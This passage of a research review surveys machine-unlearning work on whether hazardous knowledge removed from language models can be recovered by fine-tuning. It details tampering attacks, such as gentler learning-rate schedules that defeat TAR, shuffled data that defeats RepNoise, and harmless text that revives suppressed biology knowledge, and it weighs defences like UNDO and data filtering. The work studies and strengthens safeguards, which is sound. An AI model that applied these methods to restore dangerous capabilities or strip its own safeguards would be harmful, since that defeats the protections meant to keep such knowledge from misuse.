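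Fine-tuning can recover knowledge that questioning misses, but it can also teach the model something new. If an unlearned model passes a biology test after being trained on a biology textbook, it may have recovered its old knowledge or learned the answers from the textbook. Deeb and Roger designed a test that distinguishes recovery from new learning.

They begin with a strict definition of removal. Suppose the forty web pages about Marrowby had mentioned a blue scarf instead of a green one. If unlearning truly removed the fact, the final weights should be no different, apart from the random variation that all training involves. In mathematical terms:

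I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, and Y for the true answer. I is *mutual information*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If it is zero, even someone who could read the weights perfectly would learn nothing about the colour of the scarf.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in four steps:

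1. Collect facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years in which unrelated events happened.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on four-fifths of the facts, called T.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth, called V.

Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If retraining a model on the first fact also brings back the second, the second must still have been in its weights.

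Deeb and Roger applied this to Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. They used three sets of facts the model had learned in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without its many overlapping questions. Each time they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. They unlearned plain sentences but tested with multiple-choice questions, to check that unlearning applied to the facts and not just to one way of asking about them.

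They summarise the result as a *recovery rate*:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% for every method when unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

This number needs care, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose the original model scores 80% after retraining and the unlearned one scores 70.4%. The recovery rate is 70.4/80, or 88%. But a model with no knowledge left would score 25%, which already gives a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. A fairer measure subtracts the guesses from both scores:

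(70.4 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25) = 83%

If the original model scored only 50%, a recovery rate of 88% would put the unlearned model at 44%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores would lower the recovery rate to 19/25, or 76%. Guessing therefore inflates the published rates somewhat, but most of the knowledge still came back.

Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU unlearning until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but retraining still restored much of the model's knowledge of dates. RMU could apparently ruin a model before deleting the targeted knowledge.

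The MMLU experiment comes closest to removing broad knowledge. Deeb and Roger grouped the exam's subjects into ten categories, unlearned questions from five of them, then retrained on four of those five and tested on the fifth. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, give the example of business knowledge, which came back after training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry. This suggests that the model had learned a general habit of not answering, and that training on any of the suppressed subjects undid it. But the experiment unlearned only several hundred exam questions, which cover far less than a model knows about business.

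Facts that a model had learned more recently were harder to recover after some unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, fine-tuned the model on them and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. A rate that low is close to guessing if the original model knew nearly all the birth years. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make them easier to remove. They tested only one such dataset, and an early version that accidentally repeated some names had given the opposite result.

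Even so, the result supports the worry that success on TOFU, where models also learn the facts by fine-tuning, may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

### How little training it takes

Deeb and Roger's test shows that the knowledge is still there, but it doesn't measure how much effort it would take to restore. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to remove biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B. They then tried eleven ways of getting it back, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the activations or weights. Each round of fine-tuning used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights.

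The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology for the original model and five of the methods. Representation Rerouting, like RMU, works on the model's activations. The last column gives a score for open-ended answers, and this score reflects fluency as well as knowledge.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights | Open-ended answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
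| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Tampering restored forty points after Representation Rerouting, while the best prompt restored only two, so testing with prompts alone would make the method look successful. Under tampering, every method that preserved the model's usefulness lost more than 30 points of its effect. For six of the eight methods, a single step of fine-tuning restored more than 25 points.

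TAR was the partial exception, since only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the model's accuracy by more than ten points. Che and colleagues consider this robustness unremarkable because the TAR model often struggled to write fluently. But gradient difference damaged the model just as badly and did not protect it from the attacks, so damage alone can't explain TAR's robustness. Even so, a model that struggles to write fluently would be of little use for writing proofs.

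Some of the fine-tuning text came from the forget set, so it may have taught the model a few answers. This is very unlikely to explain the whole effect, because a single step can use only a small number of passages and the test has over a thousand questions.

These results also matter to a developer who never releases the weights. Che and colleagues found that the better of their two main kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt in 64 of 65 models. It also matched or beat secret prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in 60 of 65. A developer can't test prompts that nobody has invented, but a quick round of fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of how much knowledge such prompts might extract.

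McKinney and colleagues found that 200 steps of fine-tuning on harmless biology papers undid K-FADE, RMU and ELM. When they fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text instead, the RMU and ELM models still returned to their original scores, while K-FADE was more resistant.

McKinney and colleagues propose a remedy for a company that keeps control of the weights. The company saves the change that unlearning made to the weights, and adds it again after any further training:

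new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

Reusing the changes from K-FADE lowered the biology score again, even after training on part of the forget set, and worked much better than reusing those from RMU or ELM. A company that offers fine-tuning to customers, or a developer that keeps training its own model, could do this automatically. But the knowledge stays in the weights and has to be suppressed again each time, so this offers no protection once someone else has a copy of the model.

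### Harmless text can be enough

So far, the text used to restore knowledge has mostly been about the forbidden subject or a closely related one. The knowledge may still come back even if a developer never trains on such text.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether training an unlearned model on related text can bring back answers that the text doesn't contain. In one experiment, they made a model forget Harry Potter and then trained it on excerpts from the books, leaving out every sentence that mentioned Hermione Granger. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model said "Emily" before this training and "Hermione Granger" after it. In a similar experiment with TOFU, training on one of an invented author's books brought back the title of another.

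Hu and colleagues recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been light, but longer unlearning made recovery harder. On TOFU, the attack's success rate fell after about 40 steps of retraining. Hu and colleagues also recovered hazardous biology knowledge from a model by training it on general information from public articles, after checking that this text did not directly answer any test questions.

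Łucki and colleagues needed even less data. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set brought an RMU model back to 61.6% on biology, and a thousand examples fully restored all three models they tested. They call these examples unrelated in that the retain set shares no documents with the forget set, but it includes general biology, which is fairly close to the subject being removed.

Fine-tuning on harmless text can restore deleted knowledge even when the text is unrelated to the deleted topic. Related text seemed more effective in BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, but BLUR trained each model for one pass through its text, so longer texts meant more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and counted the best result along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as passages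 about Harry.

They then tested another explanation, that sentence structure matters more than topic. They made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names using two kinds of training text. The first consisted of other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The second consisted of questions about the full names of different authors, phrased the same way as the forgotten questions.

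To measure how alike two sentences are in form, Yoon and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer sentence)

The questions about different authors averaged 0.45 on this scale when compared with the forgotten ones, against 0.23 for those about the same authors, and they restored far more. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, further training on text about the same ten authors, some of which contained their names, recovered none of the names, but training on other people's names brought them back within a few steps.

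An answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" combines a stock phrase with a name. Yoon and colleagues compared the model's loss on the two parts and found that unlearning suppressed the phrase more than the name. This seems to be why the knowledge comes back, since any text that revives the phrase can bring the name back with it. When the researchers paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that no single phrase dominated, the names stayed hidden after 50 steps of unlearning.

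For Marrowby, sentences about the town's market day might therefore do less harm than a sentence about somewhere else, such as "The people of Thornby trust any stranger in a blue hat." A company that screened its customers' training data for mentions of Marrowby would let that sentence through. Yoon and colleagues point out that a company can't easily reject such text without also turning away legitimate customers. But most of their evidence comes from TOFU's invented authors, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts from pretraining may behave differently.

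Yang and colleagues tested facts about real people that models learn in pretraining, such as which country a celebrity comes from. They unlearned these facts in two small models, then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. Accuracy on the forgotten facts rose from zero to between 13% and 33% in Llama 3.2, depending on the method, and to as much as 64% in Qwen 2.5.

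The lower figures are hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning once accuracy on the forget set had fallen to 33%, yet their scores start from zero, so they presumably count only the questions the model got wrong at that point. A model that began to guess at random would get some of those right. The 64% is too high to be explained by such guessing. It came from a model that had been unlearned by gradient ascent and had also lost over half of its accuracy on the retain set.

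This kind of recovery is the most awkward for a model meant only for formal reasoning, because the model would need such training before mathematicians could use it. Even examples that don't mention psychology could bring the deleted knowledge back, because they are written in the same everyday English as the questions about people that the model is supposed to be unable to answer.

### Was the knowledge stored, or taught again?

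Fast relearning does not by itself prove that knowledge was still in the weights, because the training text may contain the answers or enough information to work them out. For example, Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the Harry Potter model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books and brought its familiarity score close to the original model's. Hu and colleagues object that the books directly answer some of the test questions, so the model may have learned the answers again.

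The best evidence that the recovered knowledge was not retaught comes from experiments without training. For every question, Łucki and colleagues cancelled the same few directions in the activations of a model unlearned with RMU, and the model answered about 440 more questions correctly. A few directions could hardly have supplied so many separate facts, so the facts must already have been in the weights.

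When a test involves training, the obvious control is to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger did this with their invented birth years. They trained a model that had never seen the names on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, only a little above guessing, so the training text contained almost no information about the missing answers. They could not do the same for real dates, because Llama 3's pretraining data included them. A control for real facts requires a model whose developers left the subject out of its pretraining data, and such models now exist.

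A control with known hidden knowledge is also useful, because it shows whether the test can detect any. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. The unlearning didn't change the layers that had learned the facts, so the facts were still in the model. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%, which showed that the test could detect hidden knowledge.

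Deeb and Roger's test might still miss hidden knowledge. They accept that if unlearning suppressed each fact in a separate part of the model, reviving one fact would not revive the others, and hidden facts could look deleted in the test. A method might also make fine-tuning harder without removing anything. Representation Noising, one such method they tried, seemed to resist fine-tuning until they searched a wider range of training settings. A high recovery rate is therefore strong evidence that knowledge survived, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it is gone.

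The test would be even harder to apply to knowledge of people, because it needs facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as dates and birth years. Facts about persuasion don't meet that condition, because a model retrained on how flattery works could infer something about how salesmen, courtiers and swindlers behave, even if unlearning had removed all of that knowledge. Deeb and Roger say that their test doesn't cover abilities such as writing code, for which they could not easily find independent pieces, and the ability to persuade seems much more like writing code than like remembering a date. If a formal-only reasoner became manipulative again after a little training, its developer could therefore be unable to tell whether the model had retained the knowledge all along or inferred it afresh.

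## Can unlearning be hardened against fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning usually restores unlearned knowledge much faster than it could teach the same material to a model that never had it. Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this, each based on a different guess about the cause. Ordinary unlearning may fail because it doesn't train the model to withstand later fine-tuning, or because it changes the weights so little that a small amount of fine-tuning can reverse it. Which guess a developer works from determines what they change in training, and often which attacks can still recover the knowledge.

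### Rehearsing the attack

Ordinary unlearning adjusts the model as it stands and ignores what later training will do to it. TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, instead simulates the attacks in advance. A developer first unlearns the subject in the usual way, then repeats three steps 750 times:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
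2. Measure how much the copy now knows about the forbidden subject.
3. Work out which change to the copy's weights would reduce that knowledge, and make the same change to the model from before the attack.

The third step is a shortcut. An exact calculation would trace how each weight affects all 64 steps of the attack, which is very expensive, so TAR treats a change made before the attack as if it carried through to the end. The full loss is:

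loss = λ × average of L(attack(θ)) + retain loss

Here θ stands for the model's weights, attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, L measures the remaining knowledge, and λ balances the two terms.

Tamirisa and colleagues choose an L that rewards high *entropy* on hazardous text, so that the attacked copy spreads its probability evenly over the possible next words. In the Marrowby example, a model that an attacker has trained on local gossip should still give "scarf", "hat" and "kettle" about the same probability. With this loss, the defence eventually held throughout the simulated attack. When L instead rewarded high prediction error, the more obvious choice, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

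Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked Llama 3 8B models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows the models' accuracy on WMDP, with post-attack accuracy averaged over all the attacks.

| Subject | Original model | RMU, before attacks | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
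| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR lowered accuracy on the MMLU subjects it was supposed to preserve by 10.6 points on average, while RMU lowered it by less than two. Eighteen of the 26 biology attacks left the TAR model's accuracy at 30% or below, but four raised it to at least 60%, and the best reached 68%. The average across attacks therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can try many settings and needs only one to work.

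### When the attacker changes the settings

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of the original attacks on TAR's public biology model, five times each with different random seeds. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. In the reruns, each exceeded 60% at least once.

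Qi and colleagues then examined a failed attack. The attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few training steps because the gradients were enormous, and the resulting updates probably wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. This suggested that the attacker could easily fix the problem by starting with smaller updates. One of the original attacks had increased its step size over the first 30 steps and then held it constant. Qi and colleagues increased it over 100 steps and then gradually reduced it. The loss now fell smoothly, and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time.

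The gentler schedule also brought the knowledge back when the training text came only from the retain set, which TAR was not meant to remove. So TAR had left much of the knowledge in the model and made the model hard to train.

Representation Noising (RepNoise), which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise, had similar problems. Its developers reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, some runs produced a model about as harmful as an unprotected one. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples also made the model answer many harmful questions again.

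The defenders have since narrowed some of their claims. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues said that TAR could withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but in the final version of their paper they claim hundreds. They report results over several random seeds and admit that TAR is less reliable against step sizes not used in its training and against methods that train only a small set of added weights. They attribute these gaps to their choice of attacks to simulate during training, and say that they can patch particular weaknesses. TAR does resist far more attacks than earlier methods did, as they note, but an average over seeds doesn't answer the objection that security depends on the most effective attack.

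Patches can also have side effects. An early TAR model scored above 45% on biology questions when Qi and colleagues just put them in a chat format and read the answers from the model's full replies. An updated model no longer had this weakness but had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

RepNoise's developers acknowledged from the start that large training steps could defeat it. Qi and colleagues accept that an imperfect defence may still be useful for making attacks harder or preventing accidental damage, provided that its developers say exactly what it withstands. They compare this to a safe's rating, which may mean only that an expert with common tools will need 15 minutes to open the safe.

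By that standard, hundreds of steps is a low rating. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a fairly small model cost about $200. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size.

*TamperTest*, a 2026 testing framework, is meant to give a fuller picture of resistance by checking a model throughout an attack, not only before and after. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, also from 2026, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations more easily than they can fine-tune it.

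### Making the unlearned state more stable

Simulating whole attacks takes a lot of computation, so several groups have looked for a simpler property that would make an unlearned model hard to disturb. One candidate is flatness. Imagine the loss as a landscape where each point is a setting of the weights and low ground means successful forgetting. If unlearning leaves the model at the bottom of a narrow pit, even a small change to the weights can undo the forgetting, whereas on a wide, low plain the change would have to be much larger.

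In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) look for the plain with *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM). SAM replaces the ordinary forget loss with the worst value found nearby:

loss = maximum of forget loss(θ + δ), over all changes δ no larger than ρ

At each training step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) estimates which single change to the weights, up to a size ρ, would do most to undo the unlearning, then trains the model to withstand it. TAR does something similar with a 64-step attack. Fan and colleagues report that SAM and other smoothing methods consistently slowed relearning on WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark that uses news articles and books, and also made the models harder to jailbreak. But SAM protects the model only against changes up to size ρ, and an attacker can keep training until the weights have moved further than that.

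Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) focused on ordinary fine-tuning in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*. They took versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology and trained them either to solve school maths problems or to sort news stories by topic. Both tasks brought the knowledge back, even though neither involves biology. The RMU model had initially forgotten more than the NPO model, but it recovered faster. The maths result is a problem for a formal-only reasoner, because its developer would almost certainly want to train it further in mathematics.

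Their remedy, *invariant unlearning*, tries to leave the model in a state that training on an unrelated task will barely disturb. It adds a penalty to the unlearning loss:

penalty = λ × (dℓ/dw)², measured at w = 1

Here ℓ is the model's loss on the unrelated task, and w is a hypothetical factor that multiplies the model's output. If the slope dℓ/dw is zero, a slight change to w in either direction would not reduce the loss, which suggests that the model is already at a local minimum for that task. The penalty takes little compute because it needs only this one slope. Relying on one slope also makes the guarantee weak, since fine-tuning can change billions of weights in ways that w doesn't represent.

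A penalty computed on one unrelated dataset was enough to protect against fine-tuning on others. On WMDP, invariant unlearning improved robustness over RMU by an average of 23% across six fine-tuning tasks, and the models learned the new tasks just as well. This is useful protection against accidental relearning, but a developer who needs the knowledge permanently removed would want a much larger improvement.

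In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that existing unlearning methods mostly change the *dominant components* of a model's activations, the few directions along which the activations vary a great deal, and that relearning easily reverses those changes. Changes to the *minor components*, the many directions along which the activations vary only slightly, are harder to reverse.

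This could happen because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies. Suppose a layer's activations are ten times as large along one direction as along another. Fine-tuning then changes the weights for the larger direction ten times as fast, and a weight change of a given size has ten times as much effect on the output in that direction. Fine-tuning therefore repairs damage in the larger direction about 100 times as fast.

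Minor Component Unlearning therefore concentrates its changes in the small directions. Xiao and colleagues report that it resists relearning much better on three datasets. This may also be why K-FADE, which favours weight changes that barely affect ordinary text, withstood fine-tuning on Wikipedia better than RMU.

### Moving the weights further away

These explanations are hard to judge using language models, because nobody can say exactly which training documents taught a model about biology, or easily retrain a large model without them. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) instead studied small image classifiers, for which they could choose exactly which pictures a model should forget and train a comparison model without them.

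Siddiqui and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They made a classifier forget 500 of its 5,000 training pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones, because a model can recognise a typical aeroplane without having seen that particular picture. The comparison model labelled just under half of the 500 correctly.

Several unlearning methods lowered the original classifier's accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about the same level, so they appeared to have worked. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned classifiers on only the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. The same training did not change the comparison model's accuracy on those pictures, so the information must still have been in the unlearned classifiers'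 weights.

Fine-tuning on retained pictures revived forgotten knowledge slightly better than fine-tuning on new pictures from the same collection. Training on something the model has seen before seems to help revive other things it learned alongside it. Siddiqui and colleagues adapted TAR for image classifiers, but it added no resistance to fine-tuning.

They then measured how far each method had moved the weights:

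distance = ‖θᵤ − θ₀‖

The methods that failed to resist relearning had barely changed the original weights, θ₀, while those that resisted it had generally produced unlearned weights, θᵤ, that were further from θ₀.

A second test mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions:

mixed weights = (1 − t) × θ₀ + t × θᵤ

As t rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the original model to the unlearned one. For some of the vulnerable methods, accuracy never collapsed along the way, so no barrier separated the two models. A barrier did separate the comparison model from the original. But distance predicted resistance more reliably than the presence of a barrier did.

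Siddiqui and colleagues turned this finding into two simple methods. *Weight Distortion* adds random noise to every weight and then trains the model on the retain set to repair the damage. *Weight Dist Reg* trains on the retain set with a loss that rewards distance from the original:

loss = retain loss − λ × distance

Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. A third method, which built a barrier without moving the weights very far, was less effective.

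Neither of the two successful methods needs a forget set. They disturb everything and restore only what can be learned from the retain set. This is appealing when the target is hard to list, as knowledge of people is. But the result then depends heavily on the retain set, which in these experiments was nearly all of the original training data. The equivalent for a language model would be trillions of tokens, and if that text included novels and newspapers, training on it would restore the knowledge of people too.

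The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same broad pattern with a larger classifier and on other image collections, but they did not test their remedies on language models. Some indirect evidence suggests that how far unlearning moves the weights matters in language models too. Rounding an unlearned language model's weights to fewer digits, which developers do to save memory, can restore forgotten knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that unlearning changes each weight so little that rounding returns many of them to their old values. Rounding did not restore forgotten knowledge in their image classifiers.

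### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

A developer could go further and discard the old weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) explored this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They used *distillation*, which trains a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. Companies already use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models.

Lee and colleagues first tested whether training a model to match the outputs of one that had never learned the unwanted knowledge would prevent relearning. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an ideal comparison model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the comparison model's outputs on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. By the standard definition of unlearning, which compares only outputs, this was nearly a complete success.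 But when they fine-tuned the bilingual model on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the comparison model learned it. A model that started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the comparison model.

In practice, a developer has no ideal model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearned models as teachers and trained randomly initialized students to imitate them. The students behaved like their teachers but relearned the forbidden material much more slowly. Distillation passes on only what appears in the teacher's outputs. If those outputs state that the residents of Marrowby trust men with beards, the student learns that claim without receiving the teacher's hidden fact about scarves.

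Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called *UNDO* (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the unlearned model's weights, then repairs the damaged copy by distillation from the undamaged one. The starting weights for the student are:

student = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The setting α controls how much of the old network disappears, and β controls the size of the noise. If both are 1, the student starts as an untrained network. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a related approach, repeatedly mixing in random weights until the network resembles an untrained one.

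In UNDO, α had much more influence than β. When the forbidden subject was Korean, resistance to fine-tuning rose roughly in line with the compute used for repair, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. When a model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, UNDO made a meaningful difference only when α was at least 0.55.

At its strongest, UNDO made a model as resistant to fine-tuning as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. It reduces labelling more than it reduces compute. Filtering requires labelling every document in the pretraining data, while UNDO needed labels for only about 0.01% of the data to unlearn the teacher model, and none for the distillation text.

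The tests were fairly demanding. In the language and arithmetic experiments, Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates for each attack and reported the attacker's best result at each point. This addresses one of Qi and colleagues' main complaints. SAM and RepNoise lost much of their protection against stronger attacks, while UNDO held up after 500 steps. However, UNDO depended on a good teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher unlearned with RMU kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and its students were less resistant than those of a better teacher.

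The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO, with α at 0.25, to Gemma 2 2B, a small public model from Google. It slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity under seven kinds of attack, but lowered the MMLU score by nearly five points on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues think the model had too little repair training, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of its pretraining data, compared with 20–35% in the other experiments. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it with a longer run.

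### Tests on wider subjects

Most of the evidence for these defences comes from removing narrow targets. Siddiqui et al. removed a few hundred pictures at a time. Fan et al. and Wang et al. used the WMDP and MUSE benchmarks. Tamirisa et al. covered three hazardous subjects, but with a separate model for each.

Tamirisa and colleagues tried TAR on one broader task, making a model keep refusing many kinds of harmful requests. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The benefit was much smaller than on WMDP, though this experiment tested refusal rather than knowledge and used fewer rounds of rehearsal.

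UNDO has had the broadest test of knowledge removal. Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data, and no WMDP subject comes close to that share. However, Korean is easy to separate from English because it has its own script and mostly different words. Multiplication is harder to separate from addition. In the arithmetic experiment, the best teacher lost almost all of its ability to multiply and divide, but its accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 87.5% to about 80%. Knowledge of people is at least as broad as Korean, and it appears in nearly all ordinary English text. None of these groups tested a defence on a subject this broad and this hard to separate from what the model has to keep.

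## Is knowledge that was never learned harder to restore?

When Lee and colleagues rebuilt unlearned models by distillation, they measured success against a model retrained from scratch on filtered data. Developers can try to produce such a model directly through *data filtering*, which means leaving chosen documents or tokens out of pretraining so that the model never learns the unwanted knowledge from them. Anyone who already has a trained model would have to start again, but filtering adds little to the cost of training a new one.

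A filtered model can still learn the missing subject from text supplied later. Researchers therefore test filtered models much as they test unlearned ones, by measuring how much fine-tuning it takes for the knowledge to appear.

### Leaving out documents

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in their training text. The aim was to keep out the biology covered by the WMDP questions.

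The full filter has two stages. The first is a text search for about 6,000 technical terms, which a language model drew from WMDP's own collection of biology papers. The search covered more than 400 million documents and kept those with fewer than two of the terms, which was over 90%. A classifier can then check the rest to separate hazardous biology from harmless text that uses the same words, such as advice to cover your cough so as not to spread pathogens. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

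EleutherAI tried two versions of the filter. The strong filter dropped every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a final stage that gives extra weight to specialist writing. The weak filter was the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only about 5% of documents.

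Filtered models scored close to chance when they rated possible answers without seeing them listed as options. EleutherAI preferred this format because a model can sometimes guess the right option from the wording of the others. General knowledge scores barely changed, although the strong filter slightly lowered the MMLU score.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The test was demanding because the exam questions came from the same kind of papers. By the end, the filtered models had learned some of the biology but still scored below the unfiltered model. A model protected by *circuit breaking*, which scrambles activations on a forbidden subject much as RMU does, returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training.

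Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores, even after more than 10,000 steps, while the same training quickly undid circuit breaking. This is the clearest advantage of never learning the knowledge over hiding it, since harmless text can restore hidden knowledge. A formal-only reasoner would benefit less, because Wikipedia contains very little about dangerous viruses but a great deal about people.

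EleutherAI doesn't consider 10,000 steps of fine-tuning a high barrier. Anyone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. The group hopes that attackers will struggle to find good training text, since collecting expert material on a hazardous subject is slow and expensive. It calls its models tamper-resistant, meaning that their scores stayed below the unfiltered model's after the attack. It doesn't expect them to withstand unlimited training on high-quality text.

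Filtering also did little to stop a model from using the missing information when someone put it in the prompt. EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of WMDP's biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guess without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but only until an attacker fine-tuned it. No defence survived when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and put the abstract in the prompt. A formal-only reasoner could presumably use a psychology textbook in its prompt in the same way.

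Filtering worked for biology, but it may not work for everything a developer wants to leave out. EleutherAI also attacked models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt. The group suspects that filtering works for precise facts from a small subset of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Knowledge of people isn't quite a tendency, but little of it is precise or confined to a small subset of documents.

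### Leaving out words

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, and most documents mix subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead. Radford had seen the need for this years before, when he and his colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents. A few of the documents quoted a line or two of French, and the model picked up some basic French from the quotations.

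Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. About 77% of the documents in their training text contained at least one medical token, but their document classifier marked only 18% of documents as medical. About half the tokens in those marked documents were not medical. Filtering whole documents therefore leaves in a lot of medical text and removes a lot of non-medical text.

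They tried two ways of filtering tokens. Suppose the filter has marked "green scarf" in the sentence "The people of Marrowby trust any stranger in a green scarf". With *loss masking*, the model still reads those words but is never trained to predict them. *Token removal* also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. To measure the effect of filtering, they took each filtered model's loss on medical text and estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

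slowdown = computing power used by the filtered model ÷ computing power an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. This means the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The token-filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams, and one of them, asked how adults get botulism, listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. They also lost a little biology knowledge.

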